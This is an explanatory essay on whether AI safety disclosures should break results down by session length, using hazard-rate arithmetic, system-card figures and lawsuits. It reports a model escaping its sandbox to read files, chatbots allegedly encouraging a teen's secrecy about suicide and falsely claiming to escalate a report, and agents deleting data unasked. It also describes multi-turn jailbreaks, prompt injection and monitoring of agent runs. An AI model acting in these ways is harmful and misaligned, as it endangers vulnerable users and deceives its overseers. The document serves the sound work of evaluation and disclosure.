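# Should AI safety disclosures report behavior by session length?

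## What safety disclosures are and what session length means

AI safety disclosures are documents in which developers, outside testers and regulators record evidence about how an AI model behaves. Most summarize the evidence as one figure per risk, such as the share of harmful requests that a model declined. But one person may ask a model a single question, while another talks to it every night for months. A score from short tests may describe the first kind of use much better than the second. Reporting by session length is meant to address this by giving separate results for, say, the tenth message and the hundredth, or the first hour of a task and the tenth.

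### Three kinds of disclosure

A system card is the document a developer writes about its own model and publishes with it, describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with stricter and looser safeguards, is more than 200 pages long and covers topics from help with biological weapons to political bias.

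"Safety disclosure" is a loose label. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, distinguishes model cards, which cover one trained model, from system cards, which cover a whole product that may combine several models. Developers don't strictly follow this distinction. The agency also found that the documents varied so much that readers could hardly compare them, or tell whether a developer had left information out or didn't have it. For example, Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke down the training data by source, but its card for LLaMA 2 did not.

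The intended readers range from ordinary users to regulators, but researchers at Berkeley told the agency that long cards were not serving users or the people a system affects. Anthropic (2026) now also offers short summary tables of its cards. A breakdown by session length would have to be included in such summaries to reach most readers.

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by an organization other than its developer. Testers include government institutes, security firms and research groups such as METR, which studies how much AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations itself, but it also engaged outside testers and used their findings when deciding whether to launch. One of these testers observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and reading files outside it. The developer that granted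 access usually sees the findings first. Some testers publish their own reports; otherwise the public gets the developer's summary.

A conformity assessment under the EU AI Act is the legal procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of most of the listed high-risk uses check their own system and paperwork, a procedure called "internal control". A notified body, which is an independent assessor with official standing, is involved mainly for biometric systems, and even there a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose internal control instead. Products that already fall under EU safety law follow the procedure in that law. A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. The assessment need not produce anything for the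 public to read, and the main readers of the provider's paperwork are the authorities that can ask for it.

### Why earlier messages can affect later replies

A chat model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. OpenAI tells developers in its documentation that each text generation request is "independent and stateless", so the application has to resend the earlier messages. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same arrangement, in which the input at each turn contains all the previous history plus the new message.

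The user writes a message and the model replies. When the user writes again, the model receives the first message, its own first reply and the second message, and replies to all of it. The text it receives grows with each exchange. If each exchange adds 300 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one), then by the fiftieth reply the model is working from nearly 15,000 tokens, almost all of them written during the conversation.

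The model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed, are the same at the fiftieth reply as at the first, but the input has changed, and that can matter a great deal. A role-play the user set up early on, or a concession the model made ten messages ago, remains in the input and can make a similar reply more likely now. A test that sends one prompt with nothing before it samples the model's behavior only at the start of a conversation.

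The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, and it reaches a million tokens on some of Anthropic's models. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces can manage the window "first in, first out", dropping the oldest text first. A user's early mention of suicidal thoughts could then be missing from the input by the time it matters. Other products replace old messages with a summary (context compaction) or carry notes from one session into the next, and both practices make testing harder.

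### Turns, tokens, steps and hours

Session length can be measured in at least four ways: turns, tokens, steps and hours. A turn is one message from the user or the model, and an exchange is a user's turn plus the reply. Tokens measure the amount of text. Steps apply to agents, which are models that work on a task with tools and little supervision. Each command an agent runs or file it opens is a step, and the whole sequence is an agent run. Hours measure clock time. Depth is a position within the session, such as the fortieth turn or the two-hundredth step.

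These measures come apart quickly. Take three things that one person might do with a model in a day, with invented but plausible figures:

| Session | Turns | Tokens | Agent steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evening's chat in short messages | 200 | 15,000 | 0 | 5 hours |
| One question about a long contract, pasted in | 2 | 150,000 | 0 | 1 minute |
| A programming job handed to an agent | 2 | 600,000 | 300 | 4 hours |

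The chat has a hundred times as many turns as the contract question but a tenth as many tokens. The programming job has no more turns than the contract question but takes 240 times as long to finish. A developer could truthfully report good results "in long sessions" based on any one of these rows.

The right unit for session length depends on the suspected problem. Tokens are the natural unit if the sheer volume of text weakens the effect of safety training, and turns are better if the problem is a user who keeps pushing. For agents, steps count the opportunities to do something harmful. The number of turns is almost uninformative for agents because they can work for long periods without user input. OpenAI, for example, designed the internal model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, to work on its own for very long periods. A pause adds no text to the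 input, so an hour of silence need not affect the model, but clock time measures how long a person has been exposed to a chatbot or how long an agent has gone unsupervised.

### Three ways to report a result

The simplest figure is a single-turn score, which comes from many separate tests, each with one prompt and one reply. Anthropic's version is the "harmless response rate", the share of prompts for which the model's reply did not facilitate the requested harm. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

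A whole-conversation score comes from multi-turn tests, in which testers grade the model's behavior over a series of exchanges. Having real people play the user is slow and expensive, so developers often use a second language model instead, called a simulated user. At Anthropic, policy experts write a persona with objectives and tactics, and an older Claude model writes the user's messages to match. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so a conversation with one bad reply counts as a failure whether that reply was the second or the last.

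Reporting by session length means that the tester records where each conversation first went wrong and reports results at several points along the way. Running a multi-turn test isn't enough, because a developer can run thousands of long conversations and still publish only the overall share that passed.

The same model can score very differently on the two kinds of test. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), Fable 5.1 scored 99.3% on single-turn prompts about suicide and self-harm and 60% on whole conversations. A gap like this doesn't prove that the model gets worse as a conversation goes on, because the two tests use different material and a conversation gives the model many chances to fail instead of one.

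### Per-turn and cumulative failure rates

The effect of repeated chances is easy to calculate. Let h be the per-turn failure rate: the chance that the model fails at a given turn, having not failed before it. Only the model's own turns count here, so n turns means n replies. If h stays constant, the chance of getting through one reply safely is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − h)^n. The cumulative failure rate, the chance of at least one failure by that depth, is therefore

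1 − (1 − h)^n

When h is 1%, the cumulative rate is 9.6% after 10 replies, about 39.5% after 50 and 63.4% after 100. About two in five conversations have therefore gone wrong by the fiftieth reply, even though the model is as reliable at that reply as it was at the first.

A rising h is a different finding. It means that a reply deep in the conversation is more likely to fail than an early one, even among conversations that have gone well so far. For a rate that varies, one multiplies together the separate chances of getting through each reply and subtracts the product from 1. Compare the steady model with an invented one that never fails in its first 40 replies and then fails at 4.9% a reply:

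| Replies so far | Cumulative failures, steady 1% | Cumulative failures, late-failing model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0% |
| 40 | 33.1% | 0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.1% |

The late-failing model looks better on a single-turn test, and the two models are indistinguishable on a 50-reply test with one overall score. Only results broken down by depth show how they differ. Ending every conversation after 40 replies would eliminate all of the late-failing model's failures. The same cap would only limit the steady model's chances to fail in each conversation, and a user who started a new chat would face the same 1% risk again.

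Estimating h from test results means dividing the failures at each reply by the number of conversations still intact just before it. Of 1,000 conversations with the steady model, about 10 will fail at the first reply but only about 6 at the fiftieth, because some 390 will have already failed and dropped out of the count. Someone who plotted only the raw failures might conclude that the model was improving. Dividing those 6 failures by the roughly 610 conversations still intact gives the true rate of 1%.

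Mixing easy and hard conversations can also make the risk appear to fall as sessions get longer, even when the model has not changed. Suppose half the test conversations carry a 2% risk at every reply and the other half carry none. The combined rate starts at 1%, but the risky conversations drop out sooner, so after 50 replies the rate among the remaining conversations is about 0.5%. This effect could hide a real increase in risk with depth, which is a reason to report results for similar conversations together.

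A rise in h may have causes other than session length. Anthropic's simulated users try to steer the model gradually toward a harmful outcome, so later requests in these tests may be harder to handle than early ones. To show that length itself causes the rise, a tester would have to place the same request at different points in a session and compare the results.

### How the question became public

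On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at age 16. They allege in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and that over a few months and "thousands of chats" it became his closest confidant. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. The parents blame deliberate design choices, including persistent memory and a tendency to affirm whatever the user felt. Their claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death.

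These are allegations. The Superior Court of California (2026) has since listed the case among the coordinated ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families still pursuing such suits in San Francisco on December 1, 2026.

On the day of the filing, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming the Raines. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can be less reliable in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period, it may give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

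This was a significant admission for a developer to make about its own product, but OpenAI did not give a failure rate or the depth at which the trouble starts. OpenAI's wording about degradation claims that h rises. The hotline example does not establish that, because a model with a constant 1% failure rate would also answer correctly at first and, given enough messages, eventually get one wrong. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later put an updated model at over 95% reliability in longer, more challenging conversations, but that single figure cannot show whether OpenAI had seen a rising failure rate or a constant one.

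## The main positions

OpenAI reports a single figure for longer conversations, and there is disagreement about what developers should publish instead. Some researchers want results broken down by session length. Others think length is the wrong variable and testers should focus on harder scenarios. OpenAI relies heavily on limited release with close monitoring, and some people would rather change the product than improve the disclosures. Few of those who hold these positions set out to write about disclosure, and Anthropic's position is inferred from how it tests its models.

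### Report results by session length

People read a safety score to learn how a model will behave in use, but a score for first replies predicts later ones poorly. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a simulated user press three models for harmful information, and the share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% about a hundred messages later. They want evaluations to cover how safe replies are at each point in a conversation, how long it takes for the first unsafe reply to appear, and whether the model recovers after partly giving in.

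The per-turn failure rate describes the time to the first unsafe reply and ignores everything after it, including whether the model recovers. Recovery matters to a user who keeps talking. A model that gives an unsafe reply at message 20 and then goes back to declining is much safer than one that keeps giving unsafe replies from that point, but a whole-conversation score counts both as one failure.

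Results for each turn can also reveal changes that a whole-conversation figure doesn't show. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 conversations about medical self-treatment, of which 71.6% had at least one unsafe reply. The share of replies that were unsafe rose from 26.4% after the user's first message to 63.0% after the second, then fell to 53.1% after the third. Models also differed widely. Of the conversations that began safely, 24.4% later became unsafe with Grok 4.3 and 96.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the conversations had only three user messages, they are better evidence for testing beyond the first reply than for testing at message 100.

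Buyers also have reason to care because single-turn and multi-turn tests can rank models differently. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), GLM-4-32B came sixth on single requests and first in continuing conversations, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite fell from third to eighth. The two rankings still broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. A single-turn score therefore has some value, but it is a risky basis for choosing between models.

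Conley and Chang (2026), two security researchers at Cisco, make the buyer's case most fully. *Proprietary Problems* found large gaps, in both directions, between single-turn and multi-turn scores among 15 commercial models. Conley and Chang argue that real attackers reword refused requests and escalate gradually, and that regulators and corporate buyers who see only single-turn scores lack information they need. They suggest that developers publish both scores and break down the multi-turn one by the attacker's strategy, such as role-play, but they don't propose a breakdown by conversation length. They also suggest that someone review any model whose two scores differ by more than 15 percentage points before it is deployed.

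Supporters of finer reporting also point to how people use chatbots. Salmani and Lewis report that existing multi-turn benchmarks commonly run for three to ten turns. In the lawsuits and news reports they review, the conversations went on for weeks or months, and the harmful reply was rarely the first. These accounts describe a kind of use that a ten-turn test leaves out, though they don't prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

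An average over all replies can hide unsafe behavior late in long conversations. Suppose a tester grades 10,000 replies. Of these, 9,500 come from the first ten exchanges, where 1% are unsafe, and 500 come from beyond the fiftieth, where 20% are unsafe. The overall score would be 98% safe, but someone who keeps one conversation going for months would get most of their replies after the fiftieth exchange, where one in five is unsafe.

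### Length is the wrong variable

A skeptic can accept those numbers and still doubt that session length explains them, since the user's pressure and the model's own concessions also build up over a session. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their study doesn't separate these causes. If persistence or escalation is responsible, a result labeled "turn 50" partly reflects the test script, and a tester would learn more by varying the pressure directly.

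One experiment separates the effect of content from that of length, although it tested ordinary tasks such as coding and arithmetic, not safety. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) started with conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit. They replayed the user's messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and the final answers got slightly better on average. This also shortened the conversations, so on a subset of 264 they repeated the word until each placeholder was as long as the reply it replaced. The improvement was 0.069 with short placeholders and 0.068 with long ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the content of the earlier replies had made the answers worse and their length had made almost no difference.

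They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. This suggests that the bad results came from a few influential replies more than from a steady decline with every exchange. The experiment with long and short placeholders kept the number of turns the same, so it is good evidence against the volume of text as the cause but weak evidence about the number of exchanges.

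*AMEL* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that act as judges. Fifty turns of earlier verdicts shifted one model's verdicts on pieces of code about 2.5 times as much as fifty turns of unrelated filler did, and another model's about 4 times as much. The filler still had some effect, and the comparison used only 21 items. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, treats turn count as a weak measure of conversation history because a turn can be any length.

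The number of attempts is another rival explanation. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, depends partly on how much searching the test allows the attacker.

Anthropic already reports the risk of prompt injection by number of attempts. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in material that an agent will read, such as an email. Against Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, an attacker's chance of success was 0.6% with one attempt, 4.9% with ten and 6.5% with fifteen. If each attempt independently had a 0.6% chance of success, the same formula as for repeated replies would give 5.8% for ten attempts and 8.6% for fifteen. The extra attempts are therefore enough to explain the whole rise, without assuming that the model weakened.

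There is also some evidence that drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured at each turn how far a model's predictions of the next token departed from those of a stronger model that had the user's original goal in its input. Call that gap D. They fitted its change from one turn to the next as

change in D = a + b × D

plus random noise. When b is negative, a large gap tends to shrink, and D settles around −a/b, the level at which the expected change is zero. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, that level was 20.4.

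If safety also settled at a stable level, a test would only have to run past the settling point, and a table with rows for 10, 50 and 100 turns would show roughly the same number in each. That is a big assumption, because the runs lasted only about ten turns and measured drift away from a goal rather than safety. A short, noisy series also tends to produce a negative b even when the gap has no tendency to return to a stable level.

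Among developers, Anthropic's practice appears to fit this position best, though this is an inference, and the company does not argue for the position itself. Its new test of influence operations generates ten conversations from each of 16 scenarios. The simulated user reveals a deceptive purpose gradually, and the request may look like an ordinary job such as debugging code or sorting posts. Partial help toward a harmful outcome counts as a failure. Most of the work goes into making the scenarios hard and realistic, and the result is a percentage for each risk area, based on whole conversations. Anthropic kept the division between single-turn and multi-turn tests in its September 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5.

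Anthropic's policy experts also read the transcripts. They noticed that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The company calls sustained judgment over long conversations an area for improvement. Both sides can cite this review. Anthropic learned from the transcripts what was going wrong, and it could not have learned that from a table of results by session length. But outsiders can't tell from the company's description how often the model relaxes a limit, or how late in a conversation.

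### Rely on staged release and live monitoring

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, because test conditions never perfectly match real use. Long tasks make the mismatch worse. A persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted, and it may keep looking for a way around an obstacle where earlier models gave up. Tests built for those earlier models can miss this behavior completely. OpenAI had recently paused access to an internal model because monitored use had exposed failures that its tests did not catch.

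The company responds by starting with a small group of users and watching closely. A monitor reviews the whole run, because steps that each look acceptable can lead to something nobody would have approved. When something goes wrong, the company pauses access, turns the failure into a new test, and fixes what it can before restoring access.

The same document supports the case for testing long sessions. OpenAI writes that an evaluation should reflect the "horizon length of trajectories during real deployment", meaning that test runs should last about as long as real ones. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and it trained them to do better. OpenAI therefore accepts that length matters, at least for agents. But it says that tests before release can't be enough, and it doesn't address whether anyone should publish results by length.

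The argument works best for agents inside a company, where staff can watch every run and stop it. It works less well for consumer chatbots, because a two-week limited release cannot contain a three-month conversation. No one can observe how the chatbot behaves late in such a conversation until after general release, when a failure may already have hurt someone.

Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations with its new safeguards in place and reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but it didn't publish the counts. Research groups can't rerun OpenAI's internal deployment the way they can rerun a public test on a public model.

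### Change the product

A table protects users only if somebody reads it and acts on it, whereas a company can intervene in the conversation itself, sometimes with a large effect. In Anthropic's whole-conversation test on suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94% with the system prompt from claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. Five Claude models without a system prompt scored between 54% and 69% on the same test, so the instructions given to the model mattered more than the choice of model. The margins of error are wide (14 points on the 60% and 7 on the 94%), but the ranges don't overlap. Only claude.ai users get this benefit, and developers who build on the model without that prompt have to write such instructions themselves.

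Other safeguards use the earlier conversation to interpret the latest message. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* argues that a message can look harmless on its own while the pattern in a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. One of the company's responses is the "safety summary", which OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as a short factual note about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes the note, and ChatGPT can use it in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. Without the note, someone who talked about suicide on Monday and asks an ambiguous question in a new chat on Thursday might look like any other user.

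OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, which makes these figures hard to use. If they are relative improvements, a 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also doesn't say how many messages the conversations contained, so "long" could mean 20 or 2,000.

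Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argues for direct action on the basis of a single episode. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reviewed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. When Brooks wanted to report the episode to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for review. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. If a tool can recognize such messages, a company can use it to interrupt the conversation without first establishing at which message the trouble usually begins.

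Reminders are another option. An app can remind the user that the chatbot isn't a person or suggest a break, and some US states already require reminders from companion chatbots. An app can also remind the model of its task. When Dongre and colleagues restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, Llama 3.1 8B's drift settled at 17.6 instead of 20.4, about 14% lower. For some models the drift resumed in later turns, so the effect of an occasional reminder may not last long.

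A cap on session length is cruder. It helps mainly when a model fails late in a conversation, so anyone setting a sensible cap needs test results for different points in a conversation, even if those results stay private.

Product safeguards also need outside checks, because a company may announce protections that its product lacks. OpenAI had promised stronger safeguards for teenagers. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the group found the product still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting and lacked several of the promised safety features.

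### Where the positions are compatible

Most of these proposals can coexist. For example, a developer might run 500 long conversations based on hard scenarios and find that 150 go wrong. It could publish how many replies into each of those conversations the first failure came, and sort the failures by scenario and by how often the user had pushed the model. It could also check whether the same failures appear in a limited release, then change the product and rerun the tests. Reporting by session length requires little extra testing here because the developer has already run the conversations, though someone still has to mark the first bad reply in each transcript.

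The disagreement is about what developers should be required to do. If longer sessions are riskier only because they give the model more chances to fail, readers could calculate nearly the whole table from one per-turn failure rate and the formula in the previous section. Requiring tests at 100 turns would then take money away from better test scenarios. But if later replies are riskier in themselves, the formula understates the danger to heavy users, and so do tests that stop at turn ten.

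Staged release can complement published tests but not replace them, because a conformity assessment has to take place before a product goes on sale, and the assessor cannot wait for evidence from general use. A more practical problem is that a new system prompt can make a published table out of date within a day, as Anthropic's 34-point jump on suicide and self-harm suggests. The obvious remedy is to test the product that people use and state which version the results describe, but the tests would have to be repeated after every significant change.

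### The five disputed questions

How much weight each position deserves depends on five questions.

1. Do today's disclosures already show the effect of length? Conley and Chang think that the public lacks even paired single-turn and multi-turn scores for most models. A defender of current practice could reply that whole-conversation scores and results by number of attempts already cover much of the ground.

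2. What do laws and standards require? Conley and Chang write that US guidance and the EU AI Act call for robustness testing without specifying whether the tests should be single-turn or multi-turn. A general duty to test under realistic conditions might already be enough to require long sessions where people use a product that way.

3. Does behavior change with length itself, in conversations and in long agent runs? Salmani and Lewis found a steep decline under pressure, while Li and colleagues found that the content of earlier replies mattered and their length hardly did. Chatbots and agents may also need different answers, since an agent can run for hours with nobody pushing it.

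4. What would measurement by session length cost? Long runs use more computing and more graders' time, and the number of conversations still intact shrinks with depth, so the late estimates are the least certain. Supporters of harder scenarios have to show that the same money would find more problems there.

5. What would publication achieve? A breakdown by length could help a school choose a chatbot or shame a developer into fixing late failures. It could also tell an attacker how long to keep pushing, or reward a developer that fills its late turns with easy requests.

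## Whether today's disclosures already show the effect of length

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models over many turns and publish the results. But neither company breaks its conversation scores down by depth, and they usually don't say how many turns the conversations lasted. The nearest thing to a breakdown by length is in Anthropic's data on how its model behaved during training. Outside researchers have published depth curves, which show results at successive points in a conversation. Salmani and Lewis published one covering about a hundred messages, and *TAF-MED* gives a separate figure for each of three messages.

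### Anthropic's paired scores

In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn scores on the same subjects. It gives both kinds of scores for the bare model, which other developers use through a programming interface (API), and for the model on claude.ai with its system prompt.

| Subject | API, single-turn | API, multi-turn | claude.ai, single-turn | claude.ai, multi-turn |
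|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 100% | 94% (±7) |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 84% (±6) | 99.98% | 100% |
| Election integrity | 99.67% | 90% (±5) | 100% | 88% (±6) |

The multi-turn score is lower in five of the six pairs. The system prompt closes most of the gap for self-harm and all of it for child safety, but it makes no clear difference for elections. Anthropic ran all these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the results reflect the model more than the finished service.

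Repeated chances to fail could in principle explain all of these gaps. On the API, the model failed 0.7% of single-turn prompts about suicide and self-harm. If it failed at that rate on every reply, about 60% of conversations would still have no failures after 73 replies. The same calculation gives about 174 replies for child safety and 32 for elections. These figures are rough because the single-turn rates rest on very few failures. The election score, for example, matches one failure in 300 prompts.

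Outsiders can't compare those numbers with the real conversations, because Anthropic doesn't state the number of turns alongside its multi-turn results. If the self-harm conversations had 10 replies each, a score of 60% would imply a per-turn failure rate of about 5%, seven times the single-turn rate. If they had 50 replies each, it would imply about 1%, not far above the single-turn rate. The 14-point margin, which suggests a fairly small set of conversations, adds uncertainty. Still, a turn count would take one line to publish and would greatly narrow the range of explanations.

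Even with a turn count, the gap would not reflect length alone, because the two tests present the model with different tasks. A single-turn prompt on self-harm asks for something that could facilitate it, and the model passes if it doesn't help. In a multi-turn test, the simulated user can react to what the model writes. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even in replies that discouraged it. A model has many more chances to make that mistake in a long conversation with a distressed person than in answering a blunt request for dangerous information.

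Conversations and single-turn tests are also graded differently. Anthropic grades each conversation with a rubric written for its risk area, and for that reason warns readers not to compare scores across areas. The same caution applies to comparing a conversation score with a single-turn score in the same area.

A cleaner test would make the same request at different points in a session and grade every reply with the same rubric. Realistic scenarios alone can't show whether session length affects behavior, though Anthropic may have good reasons to focus on them.

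Anthropic reports some of its multi-turn evidence without a score. For disordered eating, it publishes a single-turn score of 95.69% on the API but describes multi-turn behavior only in words. Its reviewers noticed that the model still tended to calculate calorie figures for users who described restricting their food, mostly to persuade them to eat more. Anthropic publishes a separate score for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, only for single-turn prompts. If a model became needlessly cautious late in a conversation, that would be hard to spot in the published numbers.

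The card's most direct statement about length in chat comes from the reviewers, who wrote that the model needs to sustain its judgments better over long conversations. They also wrote that the problem was "not pervasive" in testing, and that the model still declined the most dangerous steps. In one test on influence operations, it helped with ordinary campaign messages but wouldn't write the posting schedule and backdated account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

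Anthropic probably omits turn counts and results by conversation depth because it uses the scores mainly to compare one model with the next. For example, it summarized the multi-turn behavior of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, as in line with that of Opus 4.8. The number of turns hardly matters for such a comparison, provided it is the same for both models. It matters much more to someone deciding whether to offer the model to people who will talk to it for hours.

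### OpenAI's scores for late replies

Many of OpenAI's scores have the opposite problem, because they measure a reply late in a conversation with no early reply for comparison. In its GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025, OpenAI says its offline safety tests are "typically very long conversations" in which earlier models have already behaved badly. The new model receives the whole conversation, including the bad replies, and writes the next reply. The score is how often that reply is acceptable.

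This is a hard test, and a sensible one for a company that wants to fix known failures. It also means that the usual criticism of single scores, that they describe only the start of a conversation, doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's scores. But the history combines length with bad replies. Li and colleagues found that the content of a model's earlier replies could damage later ones, while the length of the earlier replies hardly mattered, so a low score here might have little to do with length. OpenAI could separate the two by rerunning the test with good replies of equal length in place of the bad ones.

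Two months after the Raine lawsuit and its own admission about long conversations, the company published OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), on sensitive conversations. It compares the ChatGPT model of August 15, 2025 with an update of October 3, which OpenAI had prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. The scores are shares of replies that did not break the relevant policy:

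| Category | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis or mania) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, user expresses intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |

These are large improvements, although OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which lowers the older model's scores. The company notes that the error rates do not represent average use. The addendum provides almost no information about the effect of length. It gives one score per category and does not report the number of turns or separate results for long conversations, even though OpenAI had said its safeguards were weaker there. The tests belong to the same benchmark series as those in the GPT-5.1 card, so they probably include many long conversations, but a reader of the addendum alone would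 not know this.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers a pair of voice models, comes slightly closer to showing the effect of length. OpenAI used one set of test prompts drawn from real voice chats and another that it generated from its safety policies. OpenAI writes that the real set often includes "longer interaction histories", more ambiguity and more persistent attempts to steer the model. Because these features occur together, a difference in results between the two sets couldn't show which one was responsible. The card also doesn't give the length of the histories.

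Turns are also harder to count in voice conversations. The GPT-Live models listen and speak continuously instead of waiting for the user to finish, and a user may interrupt halfway through an answer, so two testers could count different numbers of turns in the same recording. Minutes of conversation would be a more reliable measure of length for these models, perhaps along with the number of words exchanged.

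### Conversations, messages and attempts

By September 2026 OpenAI was also testing models in conversations where a simulated user responds to what the model writes. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers what OpenAI then described as its most capable broadly deployed model, reports such tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI grades every reply the model gives in these tests, whereas its standard tests grade only the last. It presents the method as a way to find problems that may emerge only over long exchanges. The published score is the share of the model's messages that complied with policy, and Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas.

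Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages, so comparing their multi-turn percentages tells a reader very little about which model is safer. Suppose a tester runs 100 conversations of 20 replies each, and 40 of them contain exactly one unsafe reply. Anthropic's method gives 60%, because 40 conversations failed. OpenAI's gives 98%, because 1,960 of the 2,000 replies were safe. If each of the 40 had contained ten unsafe replies, Anthropic's score would still be 60%, but OpenAI's would fall to 80%.

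Because OpenAI already grades each message, it could report results by depth without running extra conversations. It could sort the grades by position and publish a score for the first ten replies, the next ten and so on. It would mainly have to decide how to treat replies that come after a failure, because a model that has failed once may be more likely to fail again.

The Astra card's curve for multi-turn jailbreaks plots results against the number of attempts, not the length of the conversation. OpenAI's automated attackers converse with the model over several turns, adjusting their approach as they go. When an attacker has n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of them. A falling curve therefore shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker who can start again. A hundred separate five-turn attacks could produce a steep curve even if the model became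 no more likely to give unsafe help as each conversation went on.

Results from Gray Swan, a security firm that tests AI systems, follow the same pattern. Using a set of 1,810 prompt injection attacks, the firm estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are useful to a security team, which has to assume that attackers will try more than once.

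Anthropic has a similar test in which an attacking model may call the tested model up to 400 times while trying to complete a cyberattack. The limit shows how much effort the attacker could put in, which most of the chat results don't show. But the attacker may also rewind to an earlier state and try something else, so the 400 calls might be split among dozens of short branches instead of forming one conversation of 400 exchanges.

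This makes one of OpenAI's claims hard to assess. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". This claim about session length may well be true, but the overview doesn't specify how long the trajectories were or how the two models scored on them. The jailbreak curve in the full card doesn't show this either, because it counts attempts rather than session length.

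### The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI's most interesting evidence on real sessions comes from 54,218 past tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra write a new final turn. When Astra used a tool, another model generated a plausible result. OpenAI repeated the procedure with GPT-5.6 Sol, and a monitor graded each final turn from 0 to 4 for misaligned behavior.

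Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

This design is strong for comparing two models, since both faced the same histories. It shows much less about how a session unfolds, because a mixture of models produced the earlier turns and Astra wrote only the last one. If Astra tends to take a small liberty at step 20 and treat it as permission for a larger one at step 200, this simulation would probably miss it.

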